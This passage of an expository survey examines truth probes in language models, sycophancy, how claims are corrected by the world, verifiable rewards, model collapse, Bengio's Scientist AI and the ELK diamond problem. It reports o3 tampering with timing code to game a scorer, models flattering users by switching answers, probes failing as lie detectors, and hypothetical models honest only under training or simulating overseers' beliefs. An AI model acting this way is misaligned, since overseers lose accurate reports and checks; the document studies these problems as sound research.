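| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Another AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote about 1,200 statements of each kind except the ethical one. Ying and colleagues took 4,000 short ethical examples from an existing dataset. In these examples, "true" means that people generally recognise the behaviour as right.

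They added two datasets about lying. The first concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a short biography in which the user claimed, for example, a PhD in mathematics and named a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the response as a lie and paired it with a case in which the model kept its original answer.

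In the second dataset, "expectation-inverted" lying, true and false statements followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expected falsehoods, a true statement counted as a lie.

Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they were trained on. A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also did well on the other four. But these probes scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, barely better than chance. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it usually ranked true statements below false ones.

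When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general direction existed but training on a single dataset had failed to find it.

It's less clear that this general direction represents truth. In the expectation-inverted dataset every true statement counts as a lie, so a probe that detected literal truth would score near 0. The probes scored 0.55, which suggests that the instruction to be dishonest disrupted whatever they had been detecting. The joint probe has to rate true statements as honest in ordinary text and as dishonest after that instruction, so its direction can't keep truths on one side and falsehoods on the other across contexts. The direction seems closer to "what the speaker is supposed to say here". Many people would also hesitate to say that someone playing a liar is lying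 when they say something true.

The sycophancy result is more directly relevant to whether a model can hold a shared notion of fact. The right answer to a mathematics question doesn't depend on who asks it. If a model gives one answer to a user who prefers (A) and another to a user who prefers (C), its stated facts are neither stable nor shared. An expert's opinion is some evidence, and a person might reasonably defer to a stranger with a PhD, so not every change is flattery. But the dataset counts any switch to the user's answer as lying. A fairer test would vary the user's credentials and check whether the model defers more often to people who are more likely to be right.

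### What post-training changes, and what steering does

Many language models come in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and a chat model that has also had post-training. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truths and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, for the chat versions.

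They suggest that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood in the model's activations, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The first claim fits the numbers, and models from another family, Qwen, showed a similar pattern. The second is more speculative, because post-training could have changed the activations and the behaviour separately, and 0.74 is not a strong result even for the base models.

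They also found a measure of similarity between two probes that almost perfectly predicts how well one will do on the other's data (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the usual measure). It weights the similarity by how the activations in that data vary, which makes it the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data. The other probe is already nearly perfect there, so it's not very surprising that a probe does well when it closely tracks that probe's scores.

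Their evidence for a range of directions is more convincing. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. Each of the early directions worked well across the datasets. After removing these and other shared directions, they could still find directions that separated truth from falsehood in a single dataset but were nearly useless on the others.

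A probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Ying and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions, adding a direction to its activations while it ran and measuring how its output changed. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

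Steering with directions specific to one dataset improved the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% on average, while steering with the general direction worsened it by about 7%. The direction specific to sycophancy worsened it even more. The dataset-specific directions helped by making wrong answers less likely, and they helped most on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Steering had very little effect where the model favoured the wrong answer.

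These effects are small and come from a smaller model than the one in the main experiments. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be suitable for monitoring but not for control. They warn that even in monitoring, a probe trained on many kinds of deception could miss a new kind.

### Facts that take some working out

Poulis and colleagues compared tasks of increasing difficulty, such as recalling where Paris is and counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B could detect whether simple factual statements were true, starting in early layers. For arithmetic, they could do this only in later layers, presumably because the model has to calculate the answer before its activations can reflect whether the equation is correct.

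Some probes also failed to carry over from easy tasks to harder ones. A probe trained on statements that require only two facts, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", scored 0.57 on the version with five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. Probes trained on equations with one operation became much worse when there were two or three. The harder statements were also longer, and the study did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so it is unclear how often the models had worked out the right answer.

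Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement also turned the truth direction for simple facts almost at right angles to the original. Probes trained on arithmetic then did better on simple facts, but a probe trained on bare statements could measure the wrong direction when used on a model answering questions.

### A hundred invented cities

If a model's belief in a fact is stable, unrelated material in the prompt shouldn't weaken it. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, using a method called P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). They used 21 open models and statements about city locations, uses of medicines and word meanings.

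They first asked each model whether true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", were true, false or neither. Then they asked again after placing 100 other statements at the start of the prompt. Some were about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Others came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". The retraction rate is the share of initially accepted truths that a model no longer called true the second time. The median rates across the models were as follows.

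| Statements placed in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names spelled like real ones | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with names spelled like fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| From fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| From fiction, and true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

A typical model stopped accepting about half of the true city locations it had previously accepted, though nothing in the prompt contradicted them. Dies and colleagues got broadly similar results with 20 or 50 statements instead of 100. They think that unfamiliar material changes what models accept as true more than familiar fiction does.

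A retraction doesn't always mean that the model has lost the fact. An answer of "neither true nor false" also counts as a retraction, and after 100 sentences about places that don't exist, a model might treat the next sentence as fictional too. Some of the retracted statements were doubtful to begin with. The dataset counts "Lima is in the United States" as true because there is a Lima in Ohio, and "A violin is a string" is loosely worded at best. Even so, a person who had read about Norminsk would still say that Surat is in India, but the models often didn't.

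Dies and colleagues found far lower retraction rates when they tested probes instead of answers: under 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for words. However, the two tests measure different things. In the probe test, the researchers never put the 100 statements in the prompt. They relabelled the invented or fictional statements as true, retrained the probe and checked whether it still classified the real truths as true. The model's activations for "Surat is in India" were the same throughout. The low rates show that the probe's boundary around real truths hardly moves when its labels change. They don't show whether a model's internal representation of truth stays stable after it reads statements like those about Norminsk.

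### When the conversation changes the reading

To find out what happens inside a model when the context changes, researchers have to apply a probe after the change. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked it yes-or-no questions at different points in a conversation, supplied both answers in turn, and checked which one the probe rated as more factual.

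Lampinen and colleagues began with a conversation in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, a probe trained on ordinary questions scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe may have been detecting which answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that it had to find a direction that worked for both.

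The new probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model appeared to talk about its own consciousness. In another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The probe's ratings of general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the topic of the conversation, the probe came to rate the false answers as more factual. The model's own accuracy changed in a similar way.

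| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The answer key for the consciousness questions is correct only if the model has no experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions are less open to that objection.

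The researchers replayed both conversations from existing text as if Gemma had produced them, but a live conversation about consciousness gave similar results. When they replayed a debate between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the probe's ratings changed back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories presented as the model's response to a user's request had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues take this to mean that the ratings depend on the role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge needn't have changed.

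That interpretation is plausible and somewhat reassuring about what models retain, but it is less reassuring about probes as lie detectors. An overseer would most want a warning when a long conversation had led a model into false claims, and that is when the probe's ratings reversed. Burns's method did no better, usually performing worse than chance on questions related to a long conversation and sometimes failing on general facts too.

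A change in the activations isn't always a fault, since a model should respond to new information. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied passages that were mostly relevant to the statement, such as fact-checks and film synopses. For each statement, they had a model produce a true and a false response, and took the difference between the activations as the statement's "truth vector". They then measured the angle between the vectors obtained with and without the passage. An angle of 0° would mean that the passage didn't change the vector's direction, and 90° that the two directions were unrelated.

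In all four models tested, the angle was close to 90° in the early layers and fell sharply towards the middle layers, but never reached 0°. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it. We might expect this of a system that takes account of evidence. But the responses came from instructions to support or refute the statement, so for any one statement the "truth vector" is also the difference between supporting and refuting it. Part of the change could come from how the model handles the instruction rather than how it represents truth.

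All these studies used open models, because a researcher can't probe a model without access to its activations. The 21 models in P-StaT have about 3 to 73 billion parameters and came out between February 2024 and March 2025, so they are well behind the most capable models of 2026. Newer models may be steadier, but size alone may not make them so. Lampinen and colleagues found the largest shifts in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, somewhat weaker ones in the 12-billion version and little change in the 4-billion one.

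### Statements a model knows nothing about

A probe trained only on true and false statements has to place every statement somewhere between the two. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that this misses a third case, in which the model's training supports neither the statement nor its negation. They tested 16 open models on real statements and on invented ones like "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary probes often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false.

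Their alternative combines three probes, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the rest. It examines every token in a statement instead of only the last. It sorted statements into the three classes better than the ordinary probes and also worked better on subjects outside its training. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exactly opposite, which they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line.

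"Neither" here means that the model has no information, not that the claim is too vague to be true or false. For this third class, the probe may simply be detecting unfamiliar names, since "Staakess" and "Marbate" are strange words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements need further checking against naturally unknown or ambiguous ones.

They raise another problem, which is that nearly all of this research uses labels that come from human knowledge, not the model's. We can look at a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for doing so. A probe that learns to call the statement false may be reproducing our labels in some other way. Similarly, a probability of 0.5 could mean that the model's information is evenly balanced or that the probe can't read it. Only in the first case would the number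 be anything like the model's credence.

### Frodo and Bikini Bottom

The choice of labels matters most for fiction. Ying and colleagues label "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" true. Dies and colleagues want "true" to mean true in the real world, so they label statements like the one about Bikini Bottom "neither", even when they are correct in the story. A probe trained on the first set of labels learns to group such statements with true ones, while a probe trained on the second learns to separate them. The two studies are therefore looking for different properties, although both describe what they are looking for as truth.

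A model's activations seem able to support labelling fictional statements either as true or as not true. When Dies and colleagues relabelled these statements as true and retrained their probe, it still classified nearly all the same real truths as true. Finding a direction that fits the labels doesn't show which set of labels matches a distinction the model uses.

A direction that also fits facts about Frodo can't simply mean "true of the real world", since Frodo didn't exist. It might mean "agrees with the texts on this subject", which would be consistent with Ravfogel and colleagues' account of how such directions arise. A defender of the stronger interpretation could appeal to David Lewis, who argued in 1978 that we usually understand a sentence about a fictional character as if it began "In the story". "In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is a true statement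 about a real book. On this view, a probe for real-world truth should classify the sentence as true even without the opening phrase.

Researchers could test this by adding the missing words. If a probe rated both "In the novel, Frodo carried the One Ring" and "In real history, Frodo carried the One Ring" as true, its rating would not depend on whether the sentence was about the novel or real history. If it rated only the first as true, Lewis's reading would become more plausible. Even then, the direction might track what reliable texts say about the world rather than the world itself, because reliable texts also say that Frodo is fictional. To tell which, researchers would need to test the probe on facts that those texts get wrong or that nobody has written down.

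## How a model's claims can be corrected by the world

If the clinic's model reports 5°C when the refrigerator is at 12°C, the model or someone checking its report can detect the error only with information about the refrigerator.

Reynolds calls an output "answerable" to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. The system includes the language model, its prompt, and any records, tools, sensors and reviewers in use for the task, so a nurse who checks a report before anyone acts on it is part of the system. Reynolds excludes people whose checks could no longer make a difference, because otherwise every chatbot would get credit for the whole of human science.

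### Inherited and live correction

A model's claims are answerable to the world in part because people corrected the text it was trained on, as chemists did when they revised published boiling points. Reynolds adds that this holds only if those people were trying to get the facts right. Propagandists also revise their texts, but to influence an audience or fit a party line. A model trained on propaganda inherits those revisions too, so training on a large and consistent body of text does not guarantee that a model's claims are answerable to the world.

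A source has live answerability only if a new mismatch between its output and the world can affect what it outputs now. The assay is the only one of the two sources of "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" that meets this requirement. If its instrument drifted overnight, the laboratory can detect the drift with a reference standard and withdraw the figure.

If a user points out a mistake in a chat, the model can revise its answer, but its weights stay the same. The next user may therefore get the same mistake, unless the correction goes into a memory that later sessions load.

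### What it takes to catch a new error

Corrective control requires more than answerability. It is the present ability to detect and repair a new error. Reynolds says it depends on five features, and a clinic could lack any of them.

| Feature | What it requires | How the clinic could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Target access | Changes in the facts reach the system | The thermometer is in a different refrigerator |
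| Detectability | The system can register a mismatch against some standard | Readings arrive, but nothing compares them with the report |
| Independence of the check | The check doesn't just repeat the error | The second display copies its number from the agent's log |
| Attribution | The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response | One alarm covers ten refrigerators |
| Effective uptake | The system can make an improvement in time | The alarm sounds in an office that is empty all night |

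A system needs at least a little of each of these features, connected along a single path. Above that minimum, the features vary in degree, and Reynolds offers no formula for combining them into a score. He also distinguishes a system's capacity to correct errors from how often it does so. A very accurate system may seldom need to correct anything, while a bad one with a mediocre checker may correct errors constantly.

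A checker's independence is the hardest feature to judge. A checker from another company may have learned the same mistakes from the same websites, while the original model might catch its own error on a fresh reading. Reynolds would measure how often the checker repeats the model's errors and how often it rejects correct answers, because overall accuracy can hide both. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. One checker approves 80 of the wrong answers and rejects 20 of the right ones, and another approves 10 of the wrong answers and rejects 90 of the right ones. Both are 90% accurate, but the first catches 20 of the model's errors and the second catches 90.

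Reynolds proposes a clinical test of this account in which some questions need a guideline or record and others need a current measurement of the patient. He predicts that retrieval will help mainly with the first kind and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction between routes. He also predicts that if two checkers are equally accurate and have the same information and the same rules for revising answers, the one that shares fewer of the model's errors will correct more of them.

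These are still predictions, and Reynolds has tried the planned analysis only on simulated data. He also concedes that a simpler theory, that systems do better with more relevant information, predicts the same result in the clinical test. The extra detail in his account would be justified only if, with its categories fixed beforehand, it predicted results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than the simpler theory does.

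### Retrieval

A system with retrieval searches a collection of documents or the web and adds what it finds to the prompt. This can correct a claim that is out of date or that the model has garbled, as long as someone has recorded the right answer, but it can't catch an error in the record. Reynolds describes cases in which retrieval runs but adds nothing useful because the index is old, the passage breaks off halfway, or the search has matched the question's wording instead of its subject.

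Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, calls a model "faithful" if its output is consistent with its evidence and "factual" if the evidence is also correct. His remedy for hallucination is to let the model generate freely, compare each claim with a body of evidence, and discard any claim that doesn't paraphrase part of that evidence. This would remove claims the model made up, but if the evidence is the clinic's falsified log, "The refrigerator is at 5°C" would still pass.

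In April 2025, OpenAI researchers published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online but easy to check. GPT-4o answered 0.6% correctly without web access and 1.9% with it. Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained to search persistently, answered 51.5% correctly. The GPT-4o results show how little a search tool may add if the model uses it badly. The gap between GPT-4o and Deep Research is harder to interpret, because Deep Research also used a stronger model and its training had prepared it for questions of this kind.

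### Running code and reading instruments

A model that can run the code it writes can see error messages and failed tests, and try again. This catches crashes, arithmetic mistakes and errors in any behaviour that the tests cover. It doesn't catch a misunderstanding that is also built into the tests. For example, a program can average a file of temperatures correctly and pass every test even though the file came from the wrong refrigerator.

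Sensor data can reveal a model's errors about present conditions that no document mentions. But an image is not a calibrated measurement. A model may correctly read 12°C from a photograph of a thermometer and have no way to find out that the thermometer is three degrees off. Models also sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, so the reading itself may need checking.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology connected a language model to laboratory robots, a database of about 60,000 relationships in yeast biology, and a program that searches for logical rules. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the system produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses. The researchers selected some that involved five amino acids, and the robots tested them by growing yeast under chemical stress. The results informed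 later questions. One finding was that aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. People still did some physical work and set the limits of the research.

This example shows that a system can use measurements to revise its hypotheses. To learn how much the measurements improve them, we would have to compare it with the same system working without the results. Yeast is also one of the most studied organisms, so published work may already imply some of the answers. *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*, from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a test that avoids this problem. A model has to discover invented rules, which no training text could contain, by designing experiments with fictitious instruments.

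Feedback also differs in speed and clarity. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If a yeast culture dies, the hypothesis may be wrong or the sample may have been contaminated. In Reynolds's terms, the mismatch has reached the system, but its attribution to a cause is weak.

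### Agreement among a model's own samples

Developers can also have a model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer, which requires no outside information. This catches occasional slips, but it reinforces errors that the model makes more often than not. If a model chooses the right one of two answers 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the majority of 25 attempts will be right about 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 15% of the time.

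Taking a majority vote among a model's own answers can still help a great deal. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model averaged 71.0% on problems from a mathematics competition, and 86.7% with a majority vote. The model's wrong answers must often have differed from one another, which let the correct answer win the vote. A vote would be useless for finding the temperature of a refrigerator the model can't measure, because none of its answers would depend on that temperature.

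### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The checker may compare an answer with a key, run tests on code or verify a formal proof. Reynolds accepts that this can be real corrective control, but only over what the checker covers and only while training lasts. A model that learned arithmetic this way may be good at sums and still have no way to tell that today's sales figure is wrong.

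The checker's contribution is also easy to overestimate. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained copies of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's own samples | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
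| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet training with them produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The training must therefore have brought out an ability the model already had. Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama.

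Later that year, Mingqi Wu and colleagues offered an explanation for part of this. When they gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time, so it had very probably seen the questions in training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. Together, the two studies suggest that accurate checking matters when a model has something new to learn, but that to show this, researchers need a comparison with uninformative rewards as well as a rising score.

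Rewarding true answers may also fail to produce an honest model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an answer as truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the system believes. Developers can reward truthfulness where they know the answer, but they can't directly observe the system's beliefs. A system might therefore give true answers throughout training, when dishonesty is likely to be caught, and dishonest ones in situations that training didn't cover.

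### Rewards taken from the environment

Most questions have no answer key. In an April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI systems should learn mainly from the measured consequences of their actions. Imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know. Human ratings have a similar limit when raters judge a plan before anyone carries it out, because a system can't learn that an idea works if the raters underestimate it.

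One proposal is to take a model's rewards from its environment. A fitness assistant's reward could depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor's on exam results. People could still give feedback, but on consequences, such as how a cake tasted rather than whether the recipe looked good.

The main objection is that every such measure is a proxy for what people want. A drug can lower a resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. Software tests have the same weakness even when the answer key is correct. In June 2025, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring system in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one case, when asked to make a program faster, o3 interfered with the code that measured the time.

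Silver and Sutton anticipate the objection and suggest that a system could combine many signals and use feedback from the user to adjust the combination, so that a small amount of human data corrects a badly chosen reward. This should help with problems that users notice, but not if the assistant changes what its user wants, which a system trained on user satisfaction has some incentive to do.

Every check is a proxy, but some proxies are better than others. The thermometer is a proxy because the clinic cares whether the vaccines work, but it is much better than the agent's log because the agent can't change the reading without changing the temperature near the sensor. An agent under enough pressure might still cheat by cooling the sensor and letting the rest of the refrigerator warm up. The clinic could occasionally test a few vials and keep the results out of the agent's reward, so that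 training never teaches the agent to satisfy that check.

### "Someone said X" and "X"

Bengio's Scientist AI takes nearly the opposite approach from Silver and Sutton. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want a system that predicts what will happen but never learns from the effects of its own predictions. They worry that rewarding a system for outcomes, including its users' approval, gives it a reason to steer the world instead of describing it.

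The design first changes the training data, a step called contextualization. Most text enters the dataset as a record that someone said something, with the source and date. Only measurements, completed computations and proofs enter as facts. A web page that says "This vaccine is safe at 12°C" becomes "This page claimed on 3 May that the vaccine is safe at 12°C", which is true even if the vaccine is unsafe at that temperature.

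The model then has to explain these records. One possible explanation for the claim is that the vaccine really is safe at 12°C, and the design requires the model to assign that a probability. The author could also have misread a leaflet or copied another page. Given a question, the model should return a credence based on all the data, so a user can ask how likely it is that the vaccine is safe, as well as what people tend to say about it.

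Ten sources that make the same claim are much weaker evidence if nine of them copied the tenth than if all ten are independent. Suppose the claim starts with even odds, and a source would make it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Ten independent sources raise the odds to 4<sup>10</sup> to 1, or about a million to one. If nine copied the tenth, the odds are only 4 to 1. A model that imitates text will tend to repeat a claim that appears ten times, whereas one that explains the text can discount the copies if it identifies them.

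A separate program, the guardrail, withholds any answer that the model predicts would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar error scores, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. The proof takes a few lines, but it is harder to show that both numbers are small, and they give informal arguments for this.

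Bengio and colleagues illustrate the argument with a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To allow severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these errors and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because one mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could produce thousands of these errors at once.

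The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, because it compares the model with the best conclusion from its data, which may be wrong. If a prediction turns out badly, the outcome can enter the dataset for a later training run, but the model must not learn from it in the current one. Scientist AI therefore still needs outside measurements, and gives them priority over testimony.

The case for contextualization is so far almost entirely theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for it but give no finished algorithm, and they leave the experiments to future work. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page, which is not a complete list of its papers, included no experimental test of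 contextualization. According to LawZero (2026), Nvidia donated computing in July for training and evaluating the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### A model that learns only from itself

The effect of removing outside correction is easiest to see in a very small model. Suppose someone fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to a refrigerator's temperature readings by estimating their mean and variance (a measure of spread). She then discards the readings, draws 100 random temperatures from the curve, and fits a new curve to those. Then she repeats the process with the new curve.

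The standard fit averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean. That mean lies slightly closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the expected variance after each round is 99/100 of what it was before. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs keep a large variance and raise this average, while a typical run keeps only about 13% of the original variance. The fitted mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, because nothing corrects it towards the real temperatures.

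Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance would keep the expected variance constant, but the variance in a typical run would still fall to about 36% of its original value. Each fit adds a random error, and that error carries over into the data for the next fit.

Something similar can happen when developers train language models on the output of earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this "model collapse" and reported it in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later version on text generated by the one before it. Rare material disappeared first, and later versions became repetitive and strange. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

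But this result depends on discarding the original data. Suppose the person with the refrigerator keeps 100 real readings and fits each new curve to those plus 100 generated ones. The expected variance then settles at about 99.7% of the variance in the real readings, however many rounds she does. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a random 10% of the original text.

In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a simple statistical model to show that if each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, the expected error from noise grows in proportion to the number of generations. If new data is added to everything collected before, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial size. Their experiments with language models showed a similar contrast. Since developers rarely throw away everything people have written, the most dramatic predictions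 of collapse seem unlikely.

Keeping the original data prevents a model from drifting away from it, but doesn't correct errors that were in the data from the start or reveal later changes in the world. If the real readings date from June and the compressor fails in July, a model that matches them perfectly will be wrong about July. Generated data can improve a model if something outside the model checks it, as when a program verifies proofs before they enter the training set.

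### Does anyone compare a claim with reality itself?

An old philosophical objection to the idea that the world corrects our claims is that we can never compare a belief directly with the facts. A nurse who wants to check that the refrigerator is at 5°C looks at a thermometer, but the reading is only more evidence. If she doubts it, she can only consult another thermometer or the manufacturer. Some people conclude that only the quality of our evidence matters when we have to decide something, and that truth adds nothing.

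The best example is a pair of clinics with exactly the same evidence. The thermometer readings are normal in both, but one clinic's thermometer has a hidden fault and its refrigerator is too warm. The staff at both clinics are equally reasonable, and neither group can use the difference in temperature to decide what to do.

That is true of the staff at that moment, but the temperature still affects what happens next. In one clinic the vaccines are spoiling, and another instrument could detect this. Whoever decides which instruments to buy has to consider that all the present readings may be misleading about the temperature.

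The objection also leaves out where evidence comes from. A check compares one piece of evidence with another, but the two can have very different causes. If the refrigerator were warmer, a working thermometer would show a higher number, while the agent's log would show whatever the agent wrote. We can learn from this difference even though we have only evidence to compare.

No single source has to be beyond doubt either. Reynolds describes an inspector who judges by eye that a platform is level, while a calibrated instrument shows a slope and the technicians say the instrument is working. None of these sources automatically overrides the others. The weight each deserves depends on how reliable it has been and how well it has exposed the others' mistakes.

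The objection is right that no check is final, so a reality anchor can't be an infallible instrument. Two thermometers from the same factory may agree because the factory calibrated both against the same faulty standard. The clinic could detect the error by putting one in crushed ice and water, which stays at about 0°C regardless of the factory's standard.

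## Whether different systems arrive at the same concepts

A nurse can correct the clinic's model with a thermometer because she and the model both describe the refrigerator by its temperature. But a system that has learned its own way of predicting the world may use concepts that no person has. An agent's or model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. If two ontologies are very different, a fact stated in one may have no simple equivalent in the other, and the systems can't share a standard of fact unless someone can translate between them.

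### The diamond in the vault

The best-known version of this problem comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. It develops the thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond by controlling a vault's doors, locks and robot arms. One part of the AI, the predictor, learns to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The owner then picks a sequence whose predicted video ends with the diamond in place.

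A thief could defeat this arrangement by taking the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may well represent the theft in its activations, since modelling what happens in the vault is a good way to predict the video. But the video looks normal, so the owner won't discover the theft by watching it.

Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on examples where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would answer all of these examples correctly. A "direct translator" finds whatever in the activations corresponds to the diamond and bases its answer on that. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

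| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief carries it off in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

The training examples come from the first two rows, where the reporters give the same answers. If an example of the picture trick is included among them, it will fool the people who label it, and training will penalise the direct translator for answering correctly.

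Christiano and colleagues consider many remedies and describe how each could fail. If people use AI tools to inspect the vault more closely, the reporter could learn to simulate a person with those tools. If training favours simple reporters, the result depends on whether a translator is simpler than a simulation of a person. A translator could be very simple if one pattern in the activations stood for the diamond. If the predictor works with quantities that people have no names for, the translator would have to define "diamond" in terms of them, and simulating a person could be simpler. In early 2022 the center offered prizes for better ideas and paid out $274,000, but none of the 197 proposals solved the problem.

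This worst-case argument shows that a perfect score in training can't rule out a human simulator, not that ordinary training would produce one. How worried we should be depends largely on how close the predictor's ontology is to ours.

### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

A single agent can face a similar problem when it learns a better model of the world, as Peter de Blanc (2011) described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a refrigerator "cold", and its model contains only two states, "cold" and "warm". It then learns a model with many temperatures. Its goal doesn't specify whether 9°C counts as "cold", so the agent has to work out what the goal now means.

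De Blanc treats an ontology as a finite list of states, each with probabilities for what the agent will observe and where each action will lead. He looks for a translation φ from old states to new ones and a translation ψ back again, either of which can be probabilistic, that make the two models behave alike. If the agent translates an old state into the new model, takes an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same probabilities as if it had stayed in the old model. De Blanc measures the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for translations that make it small.

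Under the old goal, the value of each new state *s* is *U*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ψ(*t* | *s*) *U*<sub>old</sub>(*t*), where *t* runs over the old states. For example, suppose "cold" had a value of 1 and "warm" a value of 0, and ψ maps 5°C to "cold" with probability 1, 9°C with probability 0.3 and 15°C with probability 0. Their values are then 1, 0.3 and 0.
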